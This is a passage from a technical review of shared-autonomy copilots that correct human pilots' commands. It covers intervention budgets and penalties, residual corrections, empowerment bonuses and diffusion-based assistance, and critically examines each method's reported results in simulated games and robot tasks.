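The results suggest that Srivastava and colleagues' method struck a better compromise between assistance and learning but didn't resolve the trade-off, though they conclude that it did. Practising alone still gave the largest gain in lap time, and blending was still the safest way to practise parking. A copilot with an 80% share of control is also a weak baseline in a test of learning, because it leaves the student little to do. Students practised for two laps or four parking attempts and took the final test in the same session, so the study can't show whether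 people keep the skill.

The driving studies tested neither Stochastic Q Bumpers nor the 2018 rule, because both need good Q-values and the researchers found it hard to train an expert for these tasks by reinforcement learning. They describe their studies as the first to test a planner of this kind with people, so the evidence for correcting learners at random still comes from simulations.

Another way to hold back is to help with only part of the task. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) set the computer's share of control separately for steering and braking, so that a student could practise one skill while the computer helped with the rest. They chose the skill by comparing each student's driving with and without help. In a study of 50 people on the same simulated racetrack, this coaching improved driving time and smoothness more than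 independent practice.

### A fixed budget of interventions

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, want the copilot to intervene less because they expect people to dislike frequent interventions. The 2018 rule controls how often the copilot intervenes only indirectly, because nobody can tell from a tolerance of 0.6 how many commands the copilot will change. The rule also needs a new similarity function for each task.

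Tan and colleagues train their copilots in much the same way as the 2018 copilot, but limit interventions in one of three ways instead of using a similarity function and tolerance.

The simplest limit is a budget. The copilot starts each episode with a fixed number of interventions and uses one each time it changes a command. When none are left, the machine carries out every command as given. If the copilot still tries to intervene during training, it loses λ points of reward. The copilot can observe how much of its budget remains, so it can learn to save interventions for when they matter most.

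A budget is the only one of the three limits that the copilot can never exceed. But a fixed budget covers a smaller share of a longer flight. Fifty interventions cover a quarter of a 200-step landing and only 5% of a 1,000-step one. In Lunar Lander, the touchdown is the most delicate part and comes last, so a copilot that uses up its budget early can't help with it.

### A penalty for each intervention

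The second method has no fixed limit. The copilot pays λ points every time it changes a command:

reward = R(s, a, s′) − λ if a ≠ aʰ, and R(s, a, s′) otherwise

The copilot then takes the action with the highest expected total. It changes a command only if the expected gain exceeds λ, a minimum that the 2018 rule does not have.

The penalty method also avoids a second problem with that rule. In the earlier example of a drone at the edge of a landing pad, the 2018 copilot replaced a descent worth 5 with a slide worth −1. The slide was worth less because the copilot then let the pilot make a bad landing half the time.

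A copilot trained with a penalty learns from what this pilot does next and how the copilot itself will respond. If λ is 2, the copilot will override a command for the bad landing, so the next step is worth 10 half the time and 8 the other half. With a discount factor of 0.9, the slide is worth −1 − 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1, slightly more than 5, so the copilot slides and this time prevents the bad landing. If λ is 3, the slide is worth only 3.65 and the copilot lets the pilot descend. These values hold for one pilot and one penalty, so changing either requires retraining the copilot.

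Tan and colleagues illustrate the effect of the penalty with a small grid world. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, entering water loses 10, and a simulated person follows a poor route. At the highest penalties, the copilot steps in only when the person is about to enter the water. As the penalty falls, it corrects more of the route and guides the person towards the goal.

λ is hard to choose because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. A penalty of 2 might stop nearly all interventions in one game and hardly any in another, and a user has no obvious way to tell which.

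### A penalty that adjusts itself

In the third method, the user sets a target for how often the copilot may intervene and the computer finds the penalty. Let I be 1 at a step with an intervention and 0 otherwise, and let c be the number of interventions allowed per episode. The copilot should then

maximize E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ I] ≤ c

The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so a single flight may exceed it. A standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier:

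max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[Σ r + λ(c − Σ I)]

If the copilot intervenes too often, the last term is negative and a higher λ makes it more so, which pushes the copilot towards a policy with fewer interventions. To update the price at every step, Tan and colleagues divide c by the length of the episode, which gives a target intervention rate c′. After each step,

λ ← λ − η(c′ − I)

where η is a small number that sets the speed of adjustment. Say the target is 10% and η is 0.01. Each intervention raises the penalty by 0.009, and each step without one lowers it by 0.001. Nine untouched commands cancel out one intervention, so the penalty holds steady when the copilot changes exactly one command in ten.

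The sums in this objective have no discount factor. Discounting would reduce the penalty for later interventions, and Tan and colleagues see no reason to allow more of them as an episode goes on. However, their listed training settings include a discount factor of 0.99 for Lunar Lander and 0.9 for Super Mario. At 0.9, a penalty 20 steps away counts for 12% of its full size.

### Results in Lunar Lander and Super Mario

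In Lunar Lander, Tan and colleagues used versions of the laggy, noisy and sensor pilots, plus one that never acts. For each method, they tried a range of settings, trained ten copilots per setting and tested each copilot over 100 episodes. They then compared each method's total reward at a given intervention rate. Their baseline was the 2018 rule, but their description of its threshold omits the step of subtracting the lowest Q-value, so the baseline may not have been an exact copy.

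The fixed penalty did best, achieving higher rewards with fewer interventions than the 2018 rule in almost every case. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* later compared its own method with the penalty method.

The budget method did about as well as the 2018 rule with three of the pilots but did very badly with the laggy one. The laggy pilot takes many more steps to finish a flight, so the same budget covers a smaller part of the flight.

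Copilots trained with the self-adjusting penalty earned high rewards but tended to intervene often, even with targets of 0, 10% or 20%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit a user who wants very little help. They still suggest that a target of 10% lets a user say, in effect, "I do not want to lose control more than 10% of the time", but their results show that the target would not keep interventions within that limit.

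Tan and colleagues explain that the copilot keeps intervening whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty. This can't be the full explanation for a target of 0, where every intervention raises the penalty and nothing lowers it. Given enough time, the penalty should exceed the benefit of any intervention. Perhaps training ended before that happened, or the penalty rose too slowly. They do say that their step-by-step updates only approximate a solution to the constrained problem.

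The *Super Mario Bros.* experiment used the first level and a noisy pilot. The game has 12 possible actions, and the copilot sees the screen as pixels. With the penalty method, the pilot and copilot together came close to the best reward at an intervention rate of 0.21. That rate is low compared with the other methods, but the copilot still changes about one command in five, or roughly 336 in a full 1,600-step attempt.

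Tan and colleagues also found that, with the sensor pilot and a penalty of 2, the copilot intervened more often when the lander was falling fast or tilting steeply, and less often at the very start of the flight and just above the ground. In another comparison, with the methods set to intervene about equally often, the 2018 copilot made unnecessary changes above the landing pad, where the pilot was doing nothing, while the two penalty methods made few there. This fits the formula for the 2018 rule, which can override a command even when little is at stake.

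### Whether a count measures what people mind

All the pilots in these experiments were simulated. Tan and colleagues call the number of interventions a "reasonable proxy" for the user's experience, because fewer interventions mean that more of the person's commands take effect. They released an interactive demonstration of the lander but didn't report a study with people, so they have no evidence that users prefer copilots that intervene less often.

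Fewer interventions may not give the pilot a better sense of steering, because some interventions change the command more than others. If a pilot commands "left, engine off", changing it to "left, engine on" keeps the steering, while changing it to "right, engine on" reverses it. The penalty method applies the same penalty to both, and when it intervenes it takes the best action, however far that is from the command. The 2018 rule stays close to the command, so it could intervene more often and still leave the pilot with a better sense of steering.

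The link that Collier and colleagues found between larger deviations from a command and a weaker sense of agency also suggests that size matters.

A count of interventions also includes help that people have asked for. In the 2018 study, players could release the keys to let the copilot fly. If pressing no key counts as a command to do nothing, every thrust the copilot then makes is an intervention, and a copilot trained to avoid interventions would let the craft fall.

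A count of changed commands also doesn't distinguish ten scattered changes from ten in a row. At 50 steps a second, a player may not notice a single changed command, but half a second of consecutive changes could send the lander somewhere the player didn't intend.

Penalizing the size of each change would fix some of this but introduce its own bias. Suppose a machine needs to make a total correction of 10 units. A single change of 10 incurs a penalty of 1 if the penalty counts changes and 100 if it squares their size, as Javdani and colleagues did. Ten changes of 1 unit incur a total penalty of 10 either way. Counting changes therefore favours rare, large overrides, while squaring their size favours continual small adjustments. Small adjustments may feel better to someone who just wants to finish the task, but they could be worse for a learner because they are harder to distinguish from the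 learner's own steering.

Counting interventions is even less useful when a system varies its help continuously. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes BRACE, a copilot whose share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement, when the goal was least certain, and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. It gave more help near obstacles and less in open space. Compared with manual control, BRACE raised the success rate by 36.3% and cut completion time by 60.9%. Yet it changes the pilot's command at nearly every step, so by Tan and colleagues' measure it would look almost as intrusive as a copilot that ignores the pilot.

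## Small corrections to continuous commands

A copilot that adjusts nearly every command may still leave the pilot in control if the adjustments are small. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, therefore limit the size of the corrections instead of their number. Their copilot adds a correction, or residual, to each command:

a = aʰ + aʳ

Here aʰ is the pilot's command, aʳ is the correction and a is the action the machine carries out. Adding a correction works for continuous commands such as throttle settings, but not for discrete ones such as "hover" and "left". The 2018 rule needs discrete actions, because it compares the Q-values of a short list of actions.

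The idea comes from residual policy learning, in which engineers train a neural network to correct the output of a controller that already works fairly well. In shared autonomy, a person replaces that controller.

### Correcting a thrust command

In the continuous version of Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the standard public release of the game, a command is two numbers between −1 and 1. The first controls the main engine, which is off below 0 and rises from half to full power between 0 and 1. The second controls the side thrusters, which are off between −0.5 and 0.5 and rise from half to full power as the number moves from ±0.5 to ±1.

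Suppose the lander is falling too fast and the pilot commands (−0.2, −0.7), which leaves the main engine off and fires the left thruster at 70% power. A correction of (0.5, 0) changes the command to (0.3, −0.7). The main engine now fires at 65%, and the left thruster stays at 70%. The 2018 rule can also turn the engine on and keep the pilot's steering, but it can't choose how hard the engine fires.

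This correction has a size of 0.5, measured as the ordinary length of the vector. But a correction's size is only a rough guide to its effect. Adding 0.19 to the pilot's main-engine command does nothing, because the result is still below 0, while adding 0.2 starts the engine at half power.

Penalizing the length of each correction is a compromise between counting corrections and squaring their lengths, because the penalty for a total correction of 10 units is then 10 whether the copilot makes it all at once or in ten steps.

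### A floor under the average reward

Schaff and Walter train the copilot only on the general part of the reward, which covers what any pilot would want. In Lunar Lander, this part penalizes crashing, flying out of bounds and using fuel, and it encourages slow, upright flight. It leaves out the flags. The pilot never has to press a button to report success, and the copilot doesn't try to infer where the pilot is going. A driving assistant of this kind would prevent collisions and leave the route to the driver, even if the driver suddenly decided to park.

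The easiest way to prevent collisions, though, is to keep the car still. To rule this out, the copilot has to meet its safety target with the smallest corrections it can:

minimize E[‖aʳ‖] subject to J > d

J is the expected discounted total of the general reward when the pilot and copilot act together, and d is a floor that the designer sets. Like Tan and colleagues, Schaff and Walter use a Lagrange multiplier to turn the limit into a price:

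min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of E[‖aʳ‖] + λ(d − J)

λ rises while the reward is below the floor, which makes the copilot correct more, and falls once the reward is above it, which makes keeping corrections small matter more. A high λ therefore means more help here, whereas it meant less help in Tan and colleagues' method, where λ was the penalty for intervening. The training algorithm is a version of PPO that weights the size of the corrections by 1/(1 + λ) and the reward by λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4, for example, the weights are 20% and 80%.

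The 2018 rule applies its threshold to every action, whereas this floor applies to an average over many flights. Suppose a pilot flying alone earns 150 on nine flights out of ten and crashes on the tenth, earning −200, for an average of 115. If the floor is 100, the best copilot never corrects anything, and one flight in ten still ends in a crash. If the floor is 140 and every flight without a crash earns 150, the copilot has to bring crashes below about 3 in 100, and it would do this by preventing the crashes that take the least correction. A pilot who keeps diving at the ground would need large corrections and might get no help.

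*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) makes the same distinction for safe reinforcement learning in general. A limit on the expected total cost of an episode doesn't limit the cost at each step, so a machine that must be safe at every step needs a different constraint.

One advantage of using an average is that a correction that adds nothing to the reward makes the objective worse. Training therefore discourages this copilot, unlike the 2018 one, from changing harmless commands.

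The floor also holds only for the pilots used in training. λ is fixed after training, so a clumsier pilot can bring the average below d without the copilot adapting.

### Fewer crashes without more landings

Schaff and Walter first tested the method on simulated pilots. Their laggy pilot repeats its last action 80% of the time, and their noisy pilot acts at random half the time. They also built an imitation pilot from recordings of nine novices, training one network to copy each person's commands. They trained a copilot with each type of pilot and flew every pilot-copilot combination 1,000 times. Each cell gives the success rate, then the crash rate.

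| Copilot trained with | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 38.9% / 56.7% | 19.9% / 79.4% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Laggy | 55.2% / 39.7% | 49.3% / 49.5% | 0.9% / 98.8% |
| Noisy | 82.8% / 7.3% | 86.6% / 3.6% | 14.7% / 48.1% |
| Imitation | 62.4% / 29.3% | 60.2% / 16.1% | 0.3% / 1.5% |

The copilot trained with the imitation pilot cut that pilot's crash rate from 99.6% to 1.5%, but the success rate stayed at 0.3%. About 98% of flights ended in neither a crash nor a landing between the flags, because the imitation pilot still couldn't steer the lander to them. The copilot did well by its training objective, which didn't include the flags.

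The pilot's incompetence can explain that result, but it can't explain a result from the second task, Drone Reacher, in which the pilot flies a simulated quadrotor to a floating target. The laggy pilot reached the target 67.6% of the time alone. With the copilot that had trained with it, its crash rate fell from 23.4% to 0.8%, but its success rate fell to 6.0%. Schaff and Walter describe this copilot as a strong stabilizing force that prevents crashes at the expense of successes. Evidently, a copilot trained to keep its corrections small can still hold back a pilot who could do the task. The general reward encourages slow, level flight, so holding the drone nearly still may have been the way to reach the required minimum reward with the smallest corrections.

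### Trials with a placebo copilot

People did far better than the imitation pilots. Sixteen men (average age 26) played Lunar Lander and Lunar Reacher, a version in which the player steers to a floating target, sometimes in a top corner of the screen. They used the copilot trained with the imitation pilots. It had no information about which game they were playing, and Schaff and Walter didn't adapt it to individual players.

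Each player flew 20 test attempts per task with this copilot and 20 with a placebo copilot, which passed every command through unchanged. The players knew the two only as "copilot A" and "copilot B". Unlike a comparison with flying alone, a placebo controls for the effect of expecting help. However, every player had first practised alone at least ten times, so some could probably recognize a copilot that did nothing.

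With the real copilot, players succeeded about 90% of the time on average in Lunar Lander. Each player's improvement over the placebo was statistically significant in both Lunar Lander (largest p ≈ 0.00001) and Lunar Reacher (largest p = 0.004), so the same copilot helped with two tasks that require different flying.

Players rated the real copilot higher than the placebo on five-point scales for helpfulness, responsiveness, trustworthiness, collaboration and consistency in both tasks. The consistency rating is odd because the placebo did the same thing at every step. Schaff and Walter suggest that the players weren't familiar with how the lander moves. If so, they were rating the lander and copilot together, and may not have been able to tell which one caused a movement. None of the statements covered whether players had enough control, which seven of the twelve players complained about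 in 2018.

A separate group of 14 men and two women flew the simulated drone, with weaker results. Seven of the 16 succeeded significantly more often with the copilot, and 11 crashed significantly less often. Twenty attempts per condition is few for testing each person separately, so others may have improved too. Participants still rated the copilot as more helpful and trustworthy than the placebo and preferred it. But it was often seen overriding commands in order to stabilize the drone, and more attempts ran out of time with the copilot. The same problem had been more extreme with the laggy pilot.

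Schaff and Walter compare their 90% success rate with rates of 30% to 80% for individual players, which they read from a chart in the 2018 study. They warn that this is not a strict comparison. Their players had continuous thrust, while the 2018 players chose among six actions. But the 2018 lander had sturdier legs, which made landing easier, and its copilot adapted to each player. Schaff and Walter's noisy simulated pilot acted at random more often than the 2018 one (50% of the time instead of 30%), yet landed successfully more often without help (19.9% instead of 15%), which also suggests a difference in difficulty. Some of the gap between 90% and the 2018 figures could therefore come from the game or the controls.

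### The choice of training pilot

The copilot trained for 100 million steps, or about 23 days of continuous play at the game's usual 50 steps per second, so it had to train with a simulated pilot instead of a person. Schaff and Walter consider this a limitation of their method. A copilot may not help a pilot it didn't train with. In the table, the copilot trained with the laggy pilot barely helped the imitation pilot, which still crashed 98.8% of the time.

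Schaff and Walter chose imitation pilots for the human studies because these make human-like errors. During training, the simulation switched between the nine networks about once every 1,000 steps, so the copilot was trained on several styles of bad flying. They report that this made the copilot much more robust than training with an impaired expert.

Their table only partly supports this. The copilot trained with the noisy pilot had a higher success rate with all three simulated pilots, including the imitation pilot. It was worse only at preventing the imitation pilot from crashing. No person flew with the noisy pilot's copilot, so the study can't show which copilot people would have done better with. In early experiments, training on a mixture of all three pilots helped the laggy and noisy pilots slightly, but the imitation pilot crashed much more often.

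People also fly differently once they have help, and recordings of people flying alone don't show this. Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, addressed this by simulating a varied population of pilots. Four numbers describe each pilot's skill, aggressiveness, speed and tendency to go along with the assistant. The pilot keeps an estimate of where the landing platform is. Skill moves this estimate towards the platform's true position, and the tendency to go along moves it in the direction the assistant is steering. An assistant that guesses the wrong platform can therefore lead some of its training pilots towards it.

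Backman and colleagues then had 28 people land a real drone on one of several platforms from a position where depth was hard to judge. The success rate rose from 51.4% without the assistant to 98.2% with it, although the assistant had trained only on simulated pilots and didn't have the platforms' locations in advance. This is stronger evidence than the four-person drone study of 2018, in which the copilot always had the landing pad's position. But the drone always flew at the average of the pilot's and the assistant's velocities, giving each half the control, so the study supports training with varied pilots but doesn't support keeping corrections small.

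*Adaptor* (2026) also relies on variety, adding random noise to a simulated operator so that the training covers a range of operating styles.

### A simulated pilot from five minutes of data

Recordings from nine novices are easy to collect for a video game but harder to collect for a real robot. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a simulated pilot from less than five minutes of real operation, including failed attempts. They train a residual copilot with this pilot in simulation, then run the copilot on the real robot without further training.

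The robot arm performs three assembly tasks: fitting a gear onto a shaft so that it meshes with its neighbours, threading a nut onto a bolt, and inserting a peg into a hole. The parts have less than a millimetre of clearance. The operator moves a small replica arm by hand, and the robot follows.

A neural network that copies an operator tends to behave erratically in situations its training data doesn't cover, and a copilot in training keeps creating such situations. Sha and colleagues instead simulate the pilot with k-nearest neighbours (kNN). The simulated pilot finds the commands recorded when the arm's position, angle and grip were closest to their current values. It picks one of these at random, favouring the closest, and replays the next 5 to 15 commands from that point in the recording. Apart from occasional bursts of added noise, it only gives commands that a person once gave.

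The reward differs from the 2020 reward in two ways. It penalizes corrections at a fixed rate instead of using a floor and a multiplier, and it includes a bonus for completing the task. Success earns 30 points, dropping the part or running out of time loses 50, and each correction loses 0.1 times its size. At the robot's 15 commands a second, corrections of size 1 would take 20 seconds to cancel the points from a success, ignoring the discount factor. The penalty therefore allows the copilot to help a great deal. The designers also know the goal, because each task has one correct outcome. The operator's private information is mostly the route and the timing, such as when to close the gripper.

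In simulation, Sha and colleagues compared this copilot with one trained on a network that copied the same kind of brief recordings. They measured progress on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 1,000 trials. Each cell gives progress without a copilot, with the copilot trained on the copying network, and with the copilot trained on the kNN pilot, in that order.

| Simulated pilot | Peg insertion | Nut threading |
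|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 0.94 / 0.44 / 0.92 | 0.49 / 0.00 / 0.65 |
| Noisy | 0.91 / 0.44 / 0.92 | 0.24 / 0.00 / 0.69 |
| Expert | 0.99 / 0.44 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.00 / 0.74 |
| Copying network | 0.71 / 0.40 / 0.83 | 0.03 / 0.00 / 0.21 |
| kNN | 0.85 / 0.46 / 0.99 | 0.16 / 0.02 / 0.81 |

The kNN-trained copilot helped every pilot with the nut, including pilots it had not trained with. The other copilot cut the expert's progress with the peg from 0.99 to 0.44. A mismatch between pilots can't fully explain this, since the copilot also worsened the performance of the pilot it had trained with. Sha and colleagues think it rarely encountered successful states during training and learned to collect the smaller rewards available without finishing the task.

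In the peg task, the better copilot made good pilots slightly worse. This loss may matter more than it appears, because a score of 0.93 corresponds to an average error of about 1 centimetre, and the task has sub-millimetre clearance. The test pilots also aren't fully independent of the copilot. Sha and colleagues trained the expert pilot on successful runs by their own kNN pilot and copilot, and the laggy and noisy pilots are impaired versions of that expert.

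Sixteen male students then operated the real robot. Twelve novices did gear meshing or peg insertion, and four experienced operators did nut threading. They alternated between direct control and the copilot, with five to ten attempts per method depending on the task. Sha and colleagues report that with the copilot, participants succeeded more often, generally finished faster, experienced less mental and physical effort, and were more satisfied. Success at nut threading rose by up to 30%, but the four operators made only 20 attempts in total with each method. In one example on the project page for *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, average time for gear meshing fell from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds.

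The study had no placebo, and participants knew which method they were using. Their instructions said that the copilot would correct small errors and finish insertions, and told them to concentrate on coarse movements when they had its help. But the kNN pilot relies on the assumption that people operate the arm the same way with and without a copilot, which Sha and colleagues list as a limitation. The copilot still worked, so it can work despite some change in behaviour, but the study doesn't show how much change or what would happen after weeks of use.

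The assisted recordings were also better training data for a robot working alone. Sha and colleagues trained one robot on successful gear-meshing attempts made with the copilot and another on the same number made without it. In 20 tests each, the first robot grasped the gear 19 times and inserted it 9 times, while the second grasped it 6 times and never inserted it. The assisted movements were more consistent, which made them easier to imitate.

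### Keeping the pilot's options open

A residual copilot that ignores the goal can satisfy its objective by holding the machine still. *AvE*, short for Assistance via Empowerment, also avoids guessing the goal, but rewards the copilot for keeping the person able to reach many different states. Its measure is empowerment:

𝓔(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of actions, S_T is the state T steps later, and I is their mutual information, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. If each sequence fully determines the final state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach. A person who can reach eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and an obstacle that blocks four of them reduces this to 2 bits. If the final state doesn't depend on the person's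 actions, empowerment is zero.

The assistant's reward is the original reward plus c × 𝓔(s), where 𝓔(s) is the person's empowerment in state s and c sets its importance. In one illustration, a robot controls several doors. Empowerment does not increase when the robot opens a door that is too small for the person, or a second door to a room the person can already enter.

The first experiment put a simulated person in a grid with heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The person started in the centre with a block on every side. One assistant inferred the goal from two candidates. When the true goal was one of them, it always succeeded, in an average of 2.6 steps. When the true goal wasn't among them, it succeeded only 55% of the time. Sometimes it put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant was slower,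 averaging 4.8 steps, but always succeeded.

Computing empowerment is too slow for a game that a person is playing. For Lunar Lander, the researchers instead simulated ten random flights from each state and used the variance of the final positions. Variance is a crude substitute because it can be higher in a state where empowerment is lower. A lander that can reach only two points, −10 and 10, has a variance of 100 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while one that can reach nine evenly spaced points from −4 to 4 has a variance of only 6.7 but an empowerment of 3.2 bits. Final positions can also vary because of random disturbances the pilot can't control. The researchers acknowledge that their measure assumes the same amount of noise in every state.

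They added this bonus to a copilot based on the 2018 rule, with a memory of the pilot's last 20 commands. The bonus raised the success rate with the noisy simulated pilot from 8.5% to 30.7%, but made almost no difference with the laggy pilot.

Twenty people then made 50 attempts with each version of the copilot without being told how the versions differed. Both versions had trained for 500 episodes with the laggy pilot and continued to learn from each player. The average success rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). The bonus therefore improved this copilot, but the study had no condition without a copilot, so it doesn't show how much either version helped.

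Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55), and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple questions. They also rated it higher for leaving them sufficient control (4.7, compared with 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.175). In their comments, players described more stability and less control over the side thrusters. The bonus, which was meant to preserve the pilot's influence, therefore reduced some of the pilot's direct control, but most players could make use of the steadier lander.

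The weight c has to be small. The researchers tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and settled on 0.001. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, and the overcautious residual copilots failed in the same way.

The method has also done badly in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) found that, in grids with more blocks, it did worse than an assistant acting at random. In one cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 5 points, compared with 69 for random actions and 91 for a newer method. The newer method learns how much a person's actual actions affect the future, so it needs no random simulated flights. Its tests used only simulated people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied a related objective to coding assistants, and 18 people preferred an assistant that completed only the obvious next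 text and left the decisions to them.

Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues simulated an assistant that maximized its user's empowerment in a grid shared with a bystander (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025). Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, in some cases because the assistant moved a box into the bystander's way.

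Even for a single user, more options aren't always better. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. An assistant shouldn't hinder that choice just because it reduces their options. Landing a spacecraft also reduces the pilot's options, since the pilot can no longer fly it anywhere else, so a copilot that maximizes only those options may keep it in the air.

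## Intervening only when every possible goal is better served

Expert pilots land, so recordings of their flights don't teach a copilot to keep the craft in the air instead of landing. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a copilot on such recordings alone, whereas Schaff and Walter's residual copilot needed a reward and a simulated pilot.

To get the recordings for Lunar Lander, Yoneda and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an expert agent that was given the flags' location, then recorded 10 million steps of its successful flights. They deleted that location from the recordings so the copilot could learn how an expert flies but not where a particular pilot wants to land.

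### Adding noise to a command and removing it

The copilot is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the computer adds random noise to examples of expert actions, and the network learns to estimate that noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it in small steps until it has a new action that resembles the expert ones. The network also receives the current state, so it produces actions that an expert might take in that state.

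An action made from pure noise would have nothing to do with the pilot's command. The copilot therefore starts from the command, adds only part of the noise, and then removes noise over the same number of steps. If complete noising takes K steps (50 in these experiments) and the copilot stops after k, the noise share is ρ = k/K. The noised command is

ã = √ᾱ aʰ + √(1 − ᾱ) ε

where aʰ is the pilot's command, ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as ρ rises.

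Suppose the pilot commands −0.5, which means "go left". If ᾱ is 0.96, the noised command is −0.49 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and has less than a 1% chance of being positive, which would mean "go right". That chance rises to about 25% if ᾱ is 0.64, and to 46% if ᾱ is 0.04, where the direction is nearly lost. The network receives only the noised command, so with a lot of noise it produces a good expert action that may suit another pilot's goal. With very little noise, it stays close to the pilot's command, even if that command is bad.

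### How much noise to add

Yoneda and colleagues tested the copilot with simulated pilots. The table gives success rates in Lunar Lander.

| Pilot | Alone (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 21.3% | 75.0% | 26.3% |
| Noisy | 20.7% | 68.0% | 29.0% |
| Expert | 77.7% | 78.7% | 29.3% |
| Always does nothing | 0% | 27.0% | 28.0% |

At ρ = 1, every pilot succeeds a little under 30% of the time, including the one that does nothing. The copilot then lands well but chooses the site itself, and sometimes picks the right one by chance. At ρ = 0.4, the laggy and noisy pilots do far better with the copilot than either could alone.

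The best share depends on the task. In a simulation where a robot arm pushes a block into one of two zones, Yoneda and colleagues used a share of 0.2. Even this small share reduced the expert pilot's success rate from 99.0% to 94.7%.

Seventeen people then played Lunar Lander and Lunar Reacher. In each game, they made ten test attempts with the copilot and ten without, without being told which was which. With the copilot, their success rate in Lunar Lander rose from 1.8% to 32.4% and their crash rate fell from 98.2% to 61.2%. In Lunar Reacher, their success rate rose from 17.1% to 34.7%. Both gains in success were statistically significant, and players rated the copilot above unassisted control for helpfulness, consistency, responsiveness, collaboration and trustworthiness.

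A 61% crash rate is still poor, given that the noisy simulated pilot crashed on only 7.7% of flights with the same kind of help. One likely reason is that beginners get into positions that experts never do, where the network has no examples to follow. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but doubt it is critical, because corrected actions tend to keep the craft in familiar positions. The human crash rate suggests it matters more than they think.

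In a second study, 14 people used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts while watching a video feed. The copilot raised success from 89% to 100% and shortened the task by about a third. Participants rated it higher on every quality except responsiveness. Yoneda and colleagues think this is because the copilot strongly corrected commands that led away from both posts, which made people feel that it ignored their input.

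### A faster copilot with the same dial

Removing noise in many steps is slow, and it involves fresh random noise, so the same command in the same state can produce different actions. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the pilot's command as an expert action that already contains noise, and trains a second network to recover the clean action in a single step. With the laggy pilot in Lunar Lander, this cut the calculation time from 13.6 to 0.9 milliseconds, and the success rate rose from 75.7% to 87.7%. However, the landing pad never moved in this version of the game, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works when only the pilot knows the goal.

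Sun and colleagues tested the older diffusion copilot on a simulated task of plugging in a charger with half a millimetre of clearance. It never succeeded with any of the ten noise schedules they tried, although the simulated pilots succeeded 17% to 32% of the time without help. Their one-step copilot raised the success rate to between 29% and 70%, depending on the pilot. In a study of ten people inserting real pegs with a robot arm, a variant of this copilot raised the success rate from 66.7% to 83.3%.

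Sun and colleagues still set the strength of the assistance by hand. They want future copilots to adjust it during use, correcting poor commands more strongly than skilled ones.

### A vote among the possible goals

In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (Interventional Diffusion Assistance), a diffusion copilot proposes an action at every step. This action replaces the pilot's command only if it has a higher Q-value than the command under every goal the pilot might have.

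The Q-values come from an expert agent that can see the goal and has learned to reach many different ones. The pilot's goal is hidden during a real flight, so the computer looks up the expert's Q-values for each candidate goal g in turn. It then calculates the copilot's advantage:

A = (1/|G|) Σ sign[Q(s, aᶜ | g) − Q(s, aʰ | g)]

Here aᶜ is the copilot's action, aʰ is the pilot's command, and the sum is over all |G| candidate goals. The sign is +1 if the copilot's action is better for that goal, −1 if it is worse and 0 if the two are equal. The copilot intervenes only if A = 1.

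Suppose there are three landing pads. In the first case, the lander is falling fast, the pilot leaves the engine off and the copilot proposes firing it. In the second, the pilot steers left and the copilot proposes steering right. The Q-values are invented.

| Pad the pilot may want | Case 1: engine off (command) | Case 1: engine on (copilot) | Case 2: left (command) | Case 2: right (copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
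| Left | −60 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Middle | −50 | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| Right | −70 | 20 | −20 | 40 |

In the first case, firing the engine is better for all three pads, so A = (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 and the copilot intervenes. In the second case, A = (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3, so the copilot leaves the pilot's command unchanged.

In the second case, if all three pads are equally likely, steering left is worth 13.3 on average and steering right is worth 35, so hindsight optimization, which averages over the goals, would steer right. The all-goals test lets the pilot go left because left is better for one of the pads. It also lets the pilot go left if they want the right pad and pressed left by mistake. The test therefore protects pilots from actions that are bad for every goal, such as flipping over, but it rarely stops them from going to the wrong place.

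The test also ignores the size of each difference. Like the 2018 rule, it requires no minimum gain, so it allows an override that gains only 0.01 under every goal. And it lets through a command that would be disastrous for every goal but one.

### Results with simulated pilots

The researchers tested IDA in a version of Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. The noisy and laggy pilots flew expertly between bursts of noise or lag. Each cell gives the success rate, then the crash rate.

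| Assistance | Expert pilot | Noisy pilot | Laggy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
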